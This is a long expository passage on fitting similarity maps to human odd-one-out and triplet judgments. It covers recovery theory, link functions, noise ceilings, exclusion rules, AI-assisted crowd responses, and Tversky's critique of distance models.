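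Researchers can check whether the positions on the map are stable by drawing new samples from the collected answers, fitting a map to each, and seeing how much the points move. Held-out accuracy doesn't show this. *An objective measurement approach to quantify the perceived distortions of spectacle lenses* combines both checks by using the smallest number of dimensions that still predicts unseen answers well, then repeating the fit on resampled answers. Researchers need to align the maps before comparing them, because one can be a mirror image of another.

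### Factorizing a table of similarities

SPoSE and VICE need odd-one-out judgments or something close to them. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works with any table of non-negative similarities. The table can come from pairwise ratings, arrangements on a screen, brain recordings or neural network activations, so researchers can use the same method to find dimensions in both people and AI models.

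The method, SRF, looks for a table of non-negative coordinates W, with a row for each item and a column for each dimension, such that

S ≈ WWᵀ

where S is the table of similarities. In other words, the dot product of two items' coordinates should be close to their similarity. SRF minimises the squared differences, counting only the pairs for which there are data. In simulations, this recovered the true dimensions better than first filling the gaps with estimates.

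Odd-one-out judgments have to become a table first. If a pair appeared in m questions and people kept it together in c of them, its similarity is

s = (c + 1) / (m + 2)

For example, a pair that people kept together in six of eight questions gets a similarity of 0.7. The added constants prevent extreme values for pairs that appeared only a few times. The conversion discards the identity of the third item, information that SPoSE uses.

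SRF chooses the number of dimensions by hiding part of the table and predicting it from the rest. Mahner and colleagues point out that the usual way of doing this tends to choose too many dimensions. If a few dimensions produce the whole table, then most of the table is enough to work out the hidden part, so predicting it is no longer a real test. SRF avoids this by first hiding so much of the table that the rest can't determine what is missing. In simulations, it came closer to the true number of dimensions than two common methods did.

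Fitting SRF to the full THINGS dataset gave 35 dimensions, compared with 66 for the published SPoSE embedding. SRF predicted 63.97% of held-out judgments, and SPoSE predicted 64.12%. The two also predicted the similarities in Zheng and colleagues' separate test of 48 objects equally well. Overall accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer 66 dimensions to 35. But the 48 objects all came from different categories, so this test could not show whether the smaller embedding had lost finer distinctions within a category, such as those between desserts.

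## What a fitted map can and cannot recover

A map can predict every answer correctly and still get the distances wrong. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (Ellenberg and Jain, 2019) gives an example in which half of the items are close together around 0 on a line and the other half around 1. Moving the second half 1,000 units further away doesn't change the answer to any anchored triplet, because each item is still closer to its own group than to the other one, and the items in the other group keep the same order of distance from it. If half of the items are colours and half are animals, people will agree that red is more like blue than like a bird, but their answers won't show whether the bird is ten times as far from red as blue is, or a thousand times.

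This doesn't matter for some uses. Testing whether a neural network picks the same odd one out as people, for example, requires only the order of the distances. But the learner that Wynn and colleagues describe uses the sizes of the similarities, so it will generalise wrongly if the distances are wrong. The bounds on prediction error don't guarantee that the distances are right, so recovering them needs a separate theory.

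### What a complete set of answers determines

Suppose researchers had the right answer to every possible anchored triplet. They could still apply any similarity transformation to the map, which moves each point x to

S(x) = λR(x) + b

where λ is a positive number, R is a rotation or reflection, and b is a shift. This multiplies every distance by λ, so it never changes which of two distances is larger. At best, then, comparisons determine the map's shape.

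Similarity judgments about a finite number of items don't quite determine the map's shape, because moving one point slightly usually changes no answers. Since the 1960s, researchers had conjectured that this ambiguity becomes negligible in large sets. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014) proved it in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* for the case where people answer every question comparing two pairs ("are A and B more alike than C and D?"). Ery Arias-Castro extended the proof to anchored triplets in *Some theory for ordinal embedding*.

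The argument starts with items that fill a region without gaps. If two items are equally far from a third, any rearrangement that preserves all the answers must keep them equally far from it, so isosceles triangles stay isosceles and equilateral triangles stay equilateral. On a flat map, two equilateral triangles that share a side determine the point halfway between their outer corners, so the rearrangement also preserves midpoints. A continuous rearrangement that preserves midpoints keeps straight lines straight. If it also keeps equal distances equal, it can only be a similarity transformation.

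The items have to fill a connected region more and more densely as their number grows. Two separate groups, like the colours and the animals, don't meet this condition. Asking people to compare separate pairs wouldn't help, because moving one group farther from the other preserves the order of the distances between pairs too.

The map's guaranteed accuracy also depends on how densely the items fill the region. Let ε be the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest item. Arias-Castro proves that the error is at most proportional to ε when people compare all pairs, and to √ε when they answer all anchored triplets. But with n items in d dimensions, ε can't shrink faster than n^(−1/d). Halving n^(−1/d) takes four times as many items on a two-dimensional map and 2⁶⁶ times as many in the 66 dimensions of the THINGS embedding, so the guarantee is of no practical use there.

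The real error may be much smaller. For items on a line, Ellenberg and Jain improved the bound for triplets from √ε to nearly ε, and proved that the bound can't get much better. Evenly spaced items help to fix a map, because an item halfway between two others can't move without changing an answer. But number theorists know how to build large sets of whole numbers in which no three are evenly spaced, and in such a set every item can move slightly without changing any answers.

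For higher dimensions, Ellenberg and Jain ran experiments. They placed 10 to 45 points at random in one to five dimensions, worked out the answer to every triplet, and used a program to find new maps that agreed with all the answers. After lining up the old and new maps, they measured how far the points had moved. The largest displacement shrank roughly as n⁻² to n^(−2.5), whatever the number of dimensions, so doubling the number of items cut it by about three quarters or more. They caution that the program may have missed unusual maps that fit all the answers but lie far from the original.

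Some AI embeddings compare items by the angle between their coordinates, which amounts to placing every item on the surface of a sphere. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, prove that all the anchored triplets together determine such a map as the number of items grows, apart from rotations and reflections. The sphere's fixed radius sets the scale. The items need only become dense in some small patch of an ordinary or higher-dimensional sphere, but on a circle they have to fill more than half of it. For example, if hues occupy exactly half of a colour wheel, halving every angle from one end squeezes them into a quarter of the wheel without changing the order of any distances.

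### Using disagreement to measure distance

The results so far assume that people never make mistakes. Mistakes can actually be useful, provided that researchers know the link function, because the share of people who disagree then shows how large a difference is. With the logistic link function that Jain and colleagues use as their main example, the probability of answering "i is closer to j than to k" is

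p = 1 / (1 + exp(D_ij − D_ik))

where D_ij is the squared distance between i and j. Solving for the difference gives

D_ij − D_ik = ln((1 − p) / p)

If 73% of people choose j, its squared distance from i is 1 less than k's. If 95% choose it, the difference is 3. The link function therefore also fixes the scale of the map, which perfect answers cannot determine.

Jain and colleagues go from answers to a map in four steps:

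1. **Differences (Theorem 2).** If a fitted map's loss on new questions is close to that of the true map, its predicted probabilities must be nearly right, and so must its differences between squared distances. The average squared error in these differences is at most (R(Ĝ) − R(G*)) / (2C_f²). The numerator is the extra loss from the prediction bound, and C_f is the smallest slope of the link function over the differences that the map allows.
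2. **Distances, apart from a constant (Theorem 3).** Adding the same number to every squared distance leaves all the differences unchanged, so the differences can't determine that number. Jain and colleagues therefore write the table of squared distances as D = C + σJ. Here σ is the average squared distance, J has zeros on its diagonal and ones everywhere else, and C is what remains. They show that C becomes accurate as the answers accumulate.
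3. **The constant (Theorem 4).** If there are more than d + 2 items, σ equals the second-largest eigenvalue of C. An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix multiplies some vector without changing the line it lies on.
4. **The map (Theorem 5).** Adding the constant back gives all the squared distances, and the points follow from those. As the number of answers goes to infinity, the result converges to the true map, apart from its position and orientation.

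Step 3 works because most tables of numbers can't be squared distances between points in d dimensions. A table of these squared distances has exactly one positive eigenvalue. With more than d + 2 points, it also has at least one eigenvalue of zero, so its second-largest eigenvalue is zero. Subtracting σ from every entry off the diagonal raises that eigenvalue to σ.

Four dishes at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line are enough to check this. There are three pairs with a squared distance of 1, two with 4 and one with 9, so the average is 20/6 = 10/3. Subtracting it gives C:

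| | Dish at 0 | Dish at 1 | Dish at 2 | Dish at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dish at 0** | 0 | −7/3 | 2/3 | 17/3 |
| **Dish at 1** | −7/3 | 0 | −7/3 | 2/3 |
| **Dish at 2** | 2/3 | −7/3 | 0 | −7/3 |
| **Dish at 3** | 17/3 | 2/3 | −7/3 | 0 |

The eigenvalues of this table are 6, 10/3, −8/3 and −20/3. The second largest, 10/3, is the missing constant, and adding it back restores the squared distances of 1, 4 and 9.

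An error in the constant distorts the distances between similar items most. If a study estimated it as 3 instead of 10/3, the dishes at 0 and 3 would come out 2.94 apart, an error of 2%, and neighbouring dishes would come out 0.82 apart, an error of 18%.

### How many answers recovery takes

The four dishes also show why recovery can take so many answers. If the dish at 0 is the reference and the dishes at 1 and 3 are the candidates, the squared distances differ by 8, and only about one person in 3,000 would choose the farther dish. Thousands of people would have to answer this one question before a researcher could tell a difference of 8 from one of 10. If the dishes were twice as far apart, the difference would be 32, and only one person in 80 trillion would choose the farther dish.

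In the theory, this problem appears in C_f. For the logistic link function, Jain and colleagues use

C_f = ¼ exp(−6γ)

where √γ is the furthest that any point may lie from the centre of the map. The bound on the error in C contains 1/C_f², or 16 exp(12γ), which is already 2.6 million when γ = 1. A tighter proof might reduce the exponent, but the link function really does flatten out, and easy questions then reveal little about distance. For the same reason, a known link function won't locate the animals relative to the colours if nobody ever confuses the two.

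The rest of the bound shrinks slowly. The average squared error in C is at most of order

(Lγ / C_f²) · √(d n ln n / |S|)

where |S| is the number of answers, so halving the bound takes four times as many answers. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* gives this rate without the square root, which would mean that twice as many were enough. Jain and colleagues did not prove that faster rate.

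Even their slower rate applies only to C. For the complete map, they prove convergence but don't say how many answers it takes to get within, for instance, 10% of the true distances. The limits they could derive get worse as the number of items grows. In their simulations, this didn't seem to happen when there were many more items than dimensions, so they suspect a better proof exists.

Except for the prediction bound, all of this depends on using the right link function. Suppose 95% of people choose a candidate at distance 1 from the reference. The other candidate is at distance 2 under the logistic rule above, but at distance 4.4 under the ratio rule of the Crowd Kernel method, with its constant μ close to zero. Both rules predict the same answer from the same percentage, so the distances a study reports depend partly on the rule it chose.

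### When a smaller map fails

Researchers usually want a map with few dimensions, but a map with too few can be little better than random points on a line, which would satisfy half of the triplets. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* proves that, for any D of at least 240, some sets of triplets have a perfect map in D dimensions, but no map with a small constant fraction of D dimensions satisfies more than 1/2 + ε of them. The fraction is proportional to ε².

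The proof uses about nD/240 randomly chosen triplets of n items, where n is far larger than D², and sets each answer by a coin flip. With so few triplets, the answers are unlikely to contradict one another, and a map with D dimensions can satisfy them all. A map with far fewer dimensions can't, because it can reproduce only a limited number of sets of answers, as Alon and colleagues show with a counting argument.

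This result is less alarming for human data than it sounds. The D-dimensional map in the proof has 240 coordinates for every answer, enough to reproduce the coin flips it was fitted to. On new coin flips, both it and the smaller map would be right half the time. The collapse is therefore in how well maps fit the answers used to build them. Measuring accuracy on held-out answers would have shown from the start that there was nothing to recover.

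Maps with too few dimensions can also lose accuracy when the answers contain real structure. The same researchers placed 1,000 points at random on spheres in 128 to 1,024 dimensions, labelled a million triplets by the true distances, and fitted smaller maps. Maps with about 5% of the true number of dimensions were around 72% accurate. Random points on a sphere are a hard case because every dimension matters equally. The paper cites tests on six text encoders in which deleting half of the dimensions at random reduced performance by less than 10%, and performance fell steeply only after about 90% were deleted. For the THINGS judgments, a map with 35 dimensions predicted new answers almost as well as one with 66.

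A margin between the compared distances also limits the collapse. By the flattening argument of Arvanitakis and colleagues, if some map satisfies all the triplets with margin α, a map on a line can satisfy at least 1/2 + α/5 of them. With a margin of 0.2, that is 54%. Accuracy can therefore fall to within ε of one half only if every perfect map satisfies some triplets with a margin of at most 5ε. For accuracy to fall to 51%, some of the compared distances must be within about 5% of each other.

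### When the program fails

A good map may exist but be hard to find. Deciding whether any arrangement on a line satisfies a given set of triplets is already NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. The earlier result that no fast program can always do noticeably better than guessing on noisy answers depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, a common assumption in the theory of computation.

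The proof in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* uses triplets that all have the same reference item. Only each item's distance from the reference then matters, so fitting the map amounts to ranking the items from nearest to furthest. If some answers contradict others, the program has to find the ranking that agrees with as many answers as possible. Theorists had already shown that, under the same conjecture, no fast method for this ranking problem always does better than a random order. Extra dimensions don't help because they don't change the ranking problem.

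Fitting programs normally stop at a local optimum, a map that no small change improves. In *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2025) show that, under standard assumptions, no fast program can always find even a local optimum, whether it maximises the number of satisfied triplets or minimises a smooth loss of the kind that GNMDS uses. They also construct cases in which step-by-step improvement takes exponentially long, even when the map is a single line. These cases hold certain points in place by giving some triplets much larger weights than others, whereas the answers in a study with people usually all have the same weight.

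Such cases show that no program can be guaranteed to work on every dataset, but we can't infer much from them about typical datasets. In the tests by Vankadara and colleagues, soft ordinal embedding always satisfied nearly all of its training answers. This low error usually meant that the map also had the right shape when there were more than about nd log n random triplets, but not when there were fewer than half that many.

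But those answers came from actual points. People's judgments may not correspond to distances in any space. If they don't, there is no true map to recover, and a fitted map only summarizes the answers.

### What a researcher may claim

Held-out accuracy directly supports the claim that a map predicts people's answers to the type of question the study asked, without the need for a recovery theorem. Accuracy would be low if the map had too few dimensions or the program got stuck, though low accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which happened. A good fit to the training answers is much weaker evidence. In one test from the accuracy-collapse paper, a program with enough dimensions perfectly fitted a million coin-flip answers to questions about 4,000 items.

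Claims about the map's shape, such as that the desserts form a group or that cheesecake is the tiramisu's nearest neighbour, need more checking. A researcher should test whether they hold when the program starts from other random positions and when some of the answers are left out. Ellenberg and Jain refitted 25 points on a plane 50 times from the same complete set of answers, and the same point often moved furthest. Repeated fits can therefore show which positions the answers leave uncertain, but not that the rest are right, because every fit relies on the same assumptions.

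A statement such as "steak is three times as far from tiramisu as cheesecake is" also depends on the link function. It is reasonable if the items between these foods are closely spaced, there are many answers, and the ratio stays about the same under another plausible link function. Otherwise it is safer to report only that steak is further away.

Distances between well-separated groups are the least trustworthy, and more triplets of the same kind may not improve them. Ellenberg and Jain doubt that anyone should want a map to specify how far a bird is from red. If a study needs such distances, for instance to train a learner that uses the sizes of similarities, it can collect pairwise ratings for a sample of pairs from different groups, much as the researchers behind SOLID did to connect their separate sets. A researcher comparing people with a neural network can avoid the problem by counting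 how often the two give the same answer to a triplet, instead of correlating their distances.

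## Measuring how reliable the answers are

If a map predicts 64% of new odd-one-out judgments, it could be poor or close to perfect, depending on how often people give the same answers. To find out, researchers ask some of the questions more than once. They can then calculate three things:

- Agreement between people is the share of cases in which two people answer the same question the same way. Researchers put a sample of questions to many people and compare the answers pair by pair.
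- Self-agreement is the share of repeated questions that a person answers the same way both times. The repeats should come late enough for the person to have forgotten the first answer.
- The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best accuracy any model could reach. A model that makes one prediction per question does best by always predicting the commonest answer. The ceiling is therefore the share of people who give that answer, averaged over the questions.

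The ceiling is usually higher than the agreement between people. Suppose 70% of people pick the steak as the odd one out from tiramisu, cheesecake and steak, and 15% pick each dessert. The probability that two people agree is

0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535

A model that always predicts the steak is right 70% of the time, whereas two people agree 53.5% of the time. The model has no information that people lack. It scores higher because its answer is fixed, while two people's answers both vary. A model that predicts people better than they predict one another may therefore still be well below the ceiling.

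When a question is repeated, the items should also change positions. A worker who always clicks on the left-hand picture looks perfectly consistent if the pictures never move. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* collected four answers to each of 1,218 anchored triplets and swapped the positions of the two candidates in two of the four, which exposes this habit.

### How consistent the THINGS answers are

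Hebart and colleagues measured agreement on three sets of 1,000 random triplets, showing each triplet to many different workers. For each triplet, they calculated the share of workers who gave the most common answer, then averaged these shares within each set. The averages, called noise ceilings, were 68.9%, 68.7% and 67.7%, each with a margin of about one percentage point. The first set was collected much earlier than the others, so the similar results suggest that the quality of the answers held up over time.

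Guessing is right 33.3% of the time, and the ceiling is roughly 35 points higher. The map's accuracy of 64.1% is almost 31 points above guessing, or nearly 90% of the way to the ceiling.

Another set of workers saw the same 1,000 triplets twice, which gave a within-person ceiling of 86.3%. Each repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets after the original, or about a minute at the workers' median speed, so some people probably remembered what they had clicked. Hebart and colleagues therefore treat the figure as an upper bound. The gap between 68% and 86% still suggests that part of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, but the size of that part is unknown.

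### Why the usual ceiling is too high

Hebart and colleagues point out that their method slightly overestimates the between-person ceiling too, because it always uses the most common answer in the sample. The overestimate can be large when few people answer each question. If five people guess at random among three items, the most common answer gets 2.78 votes on average, or 55.6%. A researcher would conclude that a model could be right more than half the time, when no model could do better than 33.3%. With 40 people guessing, the most common answer would still get about 41% of the votes on average.

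A leave-one-person-out estimate avoids this overestimate. The researcher removes one person's answer, finds the most common answer among the others, and checks whether the two match. If two answers tie for most common, a match with either counts as half. The researcher repeats this for every person and every question and averages the results. Avitan and Golan (2025) applied the method in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* to 1,000 THINGS triplets with about 30 answers each and got 67.8%. That is within about one percentage point of all three of Hebart and colleagues' ceilings, so the overestimate seems to be small with this many answers.

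When few people answer a question, leaving one out underestimates the ceiling, because the most common answer among the rest is sometimes not the most common in the population. The table shows each method's average result with five people per question, first when everyone guesses and then for the steak example.

| Measure | Everyone guesses | 70%, 15% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| True ceiling | 33.3% | 70.0% |
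| Share giving the commonest answer in the sample | 55.6% | 71.8% |
| Leave-one-person-out estimate | 33.3% | 61.8% |
| Agreement between two people | 33.3% | 53.5% |

With 30 people, both estimates would be almost exactly 70% in the second case. Reporting both is an easy way to show how much the ceiling depends on the method. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* reports both for rankings of face pairs. The upper bound includes each participant's own ranking in the group average, and the lower bound leaves it out.

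Even when the ceiling is accurate, several different models can get close to it, and the one that best predicts people's answers may not represent the items as people do. Avitan and Golan adjusted 20 neural networks to fit the THINGS judgments, then used each one to generate artificial answers as variable as people's. They readjusted all 20 networks to fit these artificial answers and compared how well each predicted them. Even with 4.2 million artificial answers for the readjustment, the network that had generated them was the best predictor in fewer than 80% of the simulations.

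### Ceilings for ratings

When the answers are numbers, researchers use correlations instead of percentages. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, for example, measures agreement by correlating the dissimilarity tables of each pair of people and averaging the results. Here too, a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. If each table is a shared pattern plus independent noise, and two people's tables correlate at 0.49, a perfect model of the shared pattern would correlate with each person's table at √0.49, or 0.70.

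For ratings averaged over a group, a common procedure is to split the raters into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages. Call this correlation r. Each half has only half the raters, so the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full group's average:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If r is 0.6, the reliability is 0.75. The best correlation a model can reach with the group's average is the square root of that, about 0.87. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers often forget to take the square root. A model that correlates with the ratings at 0.6 would then seem to reach 80% of the maximum instead of 69%.

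An alternative, the intraclass correlation, compares how much ratings vary between items with how much they vary between raters of the same item. It suits crowd studies in which different people rate each item. *SCRIBE* (2026) used both methods on 323 items with eight ratings each, and the resulting ceilings differed by at most 0.005.

Including a person in the group average also inflates their correlation with it. According to *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), this correlation approaches 1/√n when the data are pure noise, where n is the number of people. That is 0.13 for the 61 people in the study, but it would be 0.45 for five. Underestimating the ceiling also causes problems, because researchers often report a model's score as a percentage of it. Maier and colleagues compared common estimators for brain recordings and found that they underestimate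 the ceiling in various settings, which makes models look better than they are.

### Laboratory participants and crowd workers

Haghiri and colleagues had eight students in a laboratory and a group of workers on Mechanical Turk answer the same kind of anchored triplets about 100 distorted versions of a landscape photograph. The students practised on 100 other triplets, then did the task in a dark room at a fixed distance from the screen. The workers used whatever computer they had, and their location was not controlled.

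In most comparisons, maps predicted the workers' answers about 5 percentage points less accurately than the students'. The workers' results also varied more, and the gap exceeded 10 points for the people who were hardest to predict. Combining the answers from about four sessions raised accuracy by roughly 5 points in both groups, but the gap remained, and adding more sessions didn't help. The workers' map wasn't necessarily worse, because Haghiri and colleagues tested it on other workers' answers, and careless answers in a test set lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect map.

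Three of the students answered the same 2,000 triplets on three separate days. Between 89% and 91% of their answers matched their own majority answer, so Haghiri and colleagues took about 90% as the highest accuracy a model could reach. This figure has the same upward bias as the THINGS ceiling. With three answers and two options, the majority includes at least two of the three answers, so someone who guesses at random will match it 75% of the time on average. A match rate of 90% means two of a student's answers to the same triplet agreed about 80% of the time.

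For many purposes, a loss of 5 points is acceptable in exchange for a larger and more varied group of people. The loss matters more for a map of one person's judgments, because there are no other people's answers to average out that person's mistakes.

### Repeating a whole study

With few enough items, researchers can collect every judgment twice. In *Taxonomic structure in a set of abstract concepts*, Persichetti, Shao and colleagues (2024) did this for 50 abstract nouns, which form 19,600 sets of three. One group of Mechanical Turk workers picked the odd one out in every set, and then a separate group did the same. Each pair of words appeared with all 48 possible third words, so each group's similarity score for a pair was based on 48 answers.

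The two tables of similarities correlated at 0.91. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.95 for their average. A table can be this reliable even when people often disagree about a particular question, because each entry averages over many answers.

Persichetti and colleagues then looked for groups of at least four words that appeared in both tables. They found five groups (positive emotions, negative emotions, quantities, thinking and social life), which covered 39 of the words. The other 11 words didn't belong to any stable group. This result is slightly weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because the researchers set the program's threshold for counting two words as similar at the value where the two tables agreed best.

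A second experiment tested the groups with a different task. It briefly flashed one word before another and timed how quickly people judged whether the second word was abstract or concrete. People answered faster when both words came from the same group. This is useful evidence because a flaw in the odd-one-out task could appear in both tables, where replication would miss it, but would be unlikely to affect these reaction times.

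### Attention checks and exclusions

A catch trial is a question with an obvious answer. Persichetti and colleagues added four to every 20 real questions. In each one, workers saw the words PLUS, MINUS and EQUAL in random order and had to click on EQUAL. A mistake on any of the four disqualified the whole block. Someone who guesses has only a 1 in 81 chance of passing all four, but the catch trials made up a sixth of the questions. The rule will also reject about 4% of the blocks from an attentive worker who gets 1% of catch trials wrong.

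Haghiri and colleagues used far fewer checks. They hid 20 obvious triplets in each session of 2,000 or more and excluded anyone who got over 20% of them wrong. Someone guessing at random would pass less than 1% of the time. Seven of the 60 sessions failed, all of them among the 30 that used random triplets. Among those 30 workers, the seven who failed were also the seven whose answers a map predicted worst, so the obvious triplets did identify the people whose other answers were noisy.

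Researchers can use response times to detect careless workers without asking extra questions. Persichetti and colleagues rejected blocks with an average response time below half a second and blocks in which the worker gave the same response every time. In total, they removed 276 of 1,104 people. For THINGS, Hebart and colleagues excluded workers who answered too fast in at least five batches of 20 questions. A batch counted as too fast if over a quarter of the answers took less than 0.8 seconds and over half took less than 1.1 seconds. They also excluded workers whose choices were too repetitive and workers who reported more than three different ages.

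Rules for excluding participants can also make the data look better than it is. Someone who often disagrees with the majority may be careless or may just see the items differently, and removing that person will raise the measured agreement either way. Haghiri and colleagues warn against excluding people for behaviour that doesn't fit the hypothesis. Hebart and colleagues set some of their exclusion limits in advance, but adjusted others to balance quality against how much data they lost.

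Removing difficult questions has a similar effect. *AlignFace* excluded triplets with split votes, which selects questions on which people agree. It also excluded all 30 answers from any session in which the participant failed an attention check, but that rule concerns the quality of the work. Suppose that people split 90 to 10 on half of the triplets and 60 to 40 on the rest. The ceiling for all the triplets is 75%, but it rises to 90% if the researcher drops the 60 to 40 triplets. A model's accuracy on the remaining triplets would then be weak evidence of its accuracy on ordinary ones.

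### Answers from AI

A worker may ask a chatbot for help with a study, or leave the whole study to an AI agent that operates the browser. The best evidence on chatbots comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and also worked on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. They matched the histories to 712,930 of these people's submissions.

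About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, with no clear increase between December 2022 and February 2026. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't observe. It could also be lower, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users.

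Some workers also use AI on questions they answer by clicking. About half of the submissions made with AI help used it for choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's optional detector for chatbot use checks only open-ended questions. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the submissions made with AI help, so workers risked little by using it. Still, an odd-one-out question about pictures takes under three seconds to answer, and asking a chatbot would usually take longer.

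The platform makes a large difference to reliability. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy on two platforms. They found signs of AI in the written answers of fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Amazon later announced that it would close Mechanical Turk permanently on September 30, 2026 (TechRepublic, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, 2026). The THINGS and abstract-noun judgments both came from Mechanical Turk, so anyone who repeats those studies will need to recruit workers elsewhere.

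Estimates of how many survey participants are AI agents conflict. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, reports that his company's researchers tested 5,200 participants on 10 platforms and flagged at most 1% as agents on every platform except Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector also correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Prolific has a commercial interest in these results. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people whom the researchers had tested in person. But careless people and simple scripts might also fail such tests, so AI agents may not account for all the failures.

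Traditional attention checks are a weak defence against AI agents. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that agents can pass nearly all conventional quality checks, and an instruction to click on EQUAL would probably not stop one. Newer checks can work better. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. Such a check may stop working as agents improve.

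Asking people not to use AI may also help. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants who received this request. But disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. These results provide little evidence about AI agents that answer by clicking on pictures.

AI answers are a particular problem in a study of reliability because they can make the data look more reliable. In the steak example, if 10% of the answers come from an AI system that always picks the steak, agreement between two answers rises from 53.5% to 56.9%, and the ceiling rises from 70% to 73%. At the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues found, the ceiling would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. If the study tests whether AI models judge similarity as people do, the AI answers will also make the models look more human-like.

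### A reliability checklist

1. Choose a random sample of questions before the study starts and put each one to about 30 people. A sample of 1,000 questions gave Hebart and colleagues a margin of about one point, so 250 should give about two.
2. Report the ceiling both with and without each person's own answer, along with the number of answers per question.
3. Repeat some questions to the same people, preferably on another day and with the items in different positions.
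4. Set the exclusion rules in advance. Base them on obvious questions, speed and clicking patterns, and not on disagreement with other people.
5. Keep questions with split votes when calculating the ceiling, and report how many people and answers the exclusion rules removed.
6. Limit how many answers one person can give. Persichetti and colleagues allowed at most five blocks per person, which also limits the damage from a single worker who relies on AI.
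7. Ask participants not to use AI, and run a current AI agent through the study to see whether the checks catch it.
8. Before claiming that certain items form a group, check that the group appears in the answers of two separate sets of people.

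## When one map does not fit everyone or every context

Some of the disagreement in the THINGS data probably reflects lasting differences between people rather than carelessness. Treating such disagreement as error produces an average map, so researchers who want to capture these differences have to fit more than one map, which usually takes more answers.

### Two kinds of diner

Suppose half of the respondents sort foods by taste and half by healthiness, and they compare four dishes:

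| | Healthy | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| **Sweet** | Fruit salad | Cheesecake |
| **Savoury** | Green salad | Fried chicken |

In each anchored triplet, people judging by taste or by health pick the candidate that matches the reference on their standard 95% of the time, and guess if neither candidate matches. When asked whether cheesecake is more like fruit salad or fried chicken, the taste group nearly always picks fruit salad and the health group nearly always picks fried chicken, so the pooled answers split evenly. If the candidates are fruit salad and green salad, the taste group nearly always picks fruit salad and the health group guesses, so fruit salad gets 72.5% of the pooled answers.

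With a logistic link function, one map reproduces all these percentages exactly. It puts the dishes at the corners of a square with a squared side length of ln(0.725 / 0.275), or 0.97. Its accuracy over the 12 possible triplets is 65%, which is also the noise ceiling, so the map is perfect by the usual test, even though a separate map for each group would be right 80% of the time.

The pooled map looks the same whether people fall into two groups with firm opinions or everyone is undecided. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs several answers from each person. If there are two groups, someone who finds cheesecake more like fruit salad should also find fried chicken more like green salad. A person's answers to these two questions would then follow the same standard 90.5% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were undecided.

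The difference matters when a user turns down cheesecake for health reasons. The assistant should stop suggesting fried chicken and keep suggesting fruit salad, but the two are equally close to cheesecake on the pooled map.

Pooling does have an advantage, because the square shows both taste and healthiness while each group's own map shows only one of them. *MM-MDS* similarly argues that people rating photographs each attend to a few features, so their combined ratings can reveal more dimensions than any one person used. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, pooling would be justified by assuming either that everyone shares the same mental representations or that the representations vary randomly within and between people, in which case a probabilistic map is suitable. Neither assumption fits two groups with opposite standards well.

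### Tversky's objections

The psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that even one person's judgments behave like distances. Distance is the same in both directions, for example, but Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, found that similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to "Red China" rather than the reverse. Two groups of 77 students also rated the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed between groups. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

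Tversky explained this with a model that compares lists of features instead of points:

S(a,b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The three terms measure the features that a and b share, those that only a has, and those that only b has. In "a is similar to b", people focus on a, so α is larger than β. If people know much more about China than about North Korea, putting China first gives its unshared features more weight and lowers the similarity.

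Under the model, one pair of things can also be both more similar and more different than another pair. In one group, 67% of students judged West and East Germany more similar than Ceylon and Nepal were. In another group, 70% judged the two Germanys more different. Results may therefore depend on whether participants pick the two most similar items or the odd one out.

Distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C through B can't be shorter than going directly. Tversky's example was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

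Finally, the distance between two points doesn't depend on what else is on the map. Tversky asked two groups of 35 students which country was most similar to Austria, and changed one of the three options:

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| With Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

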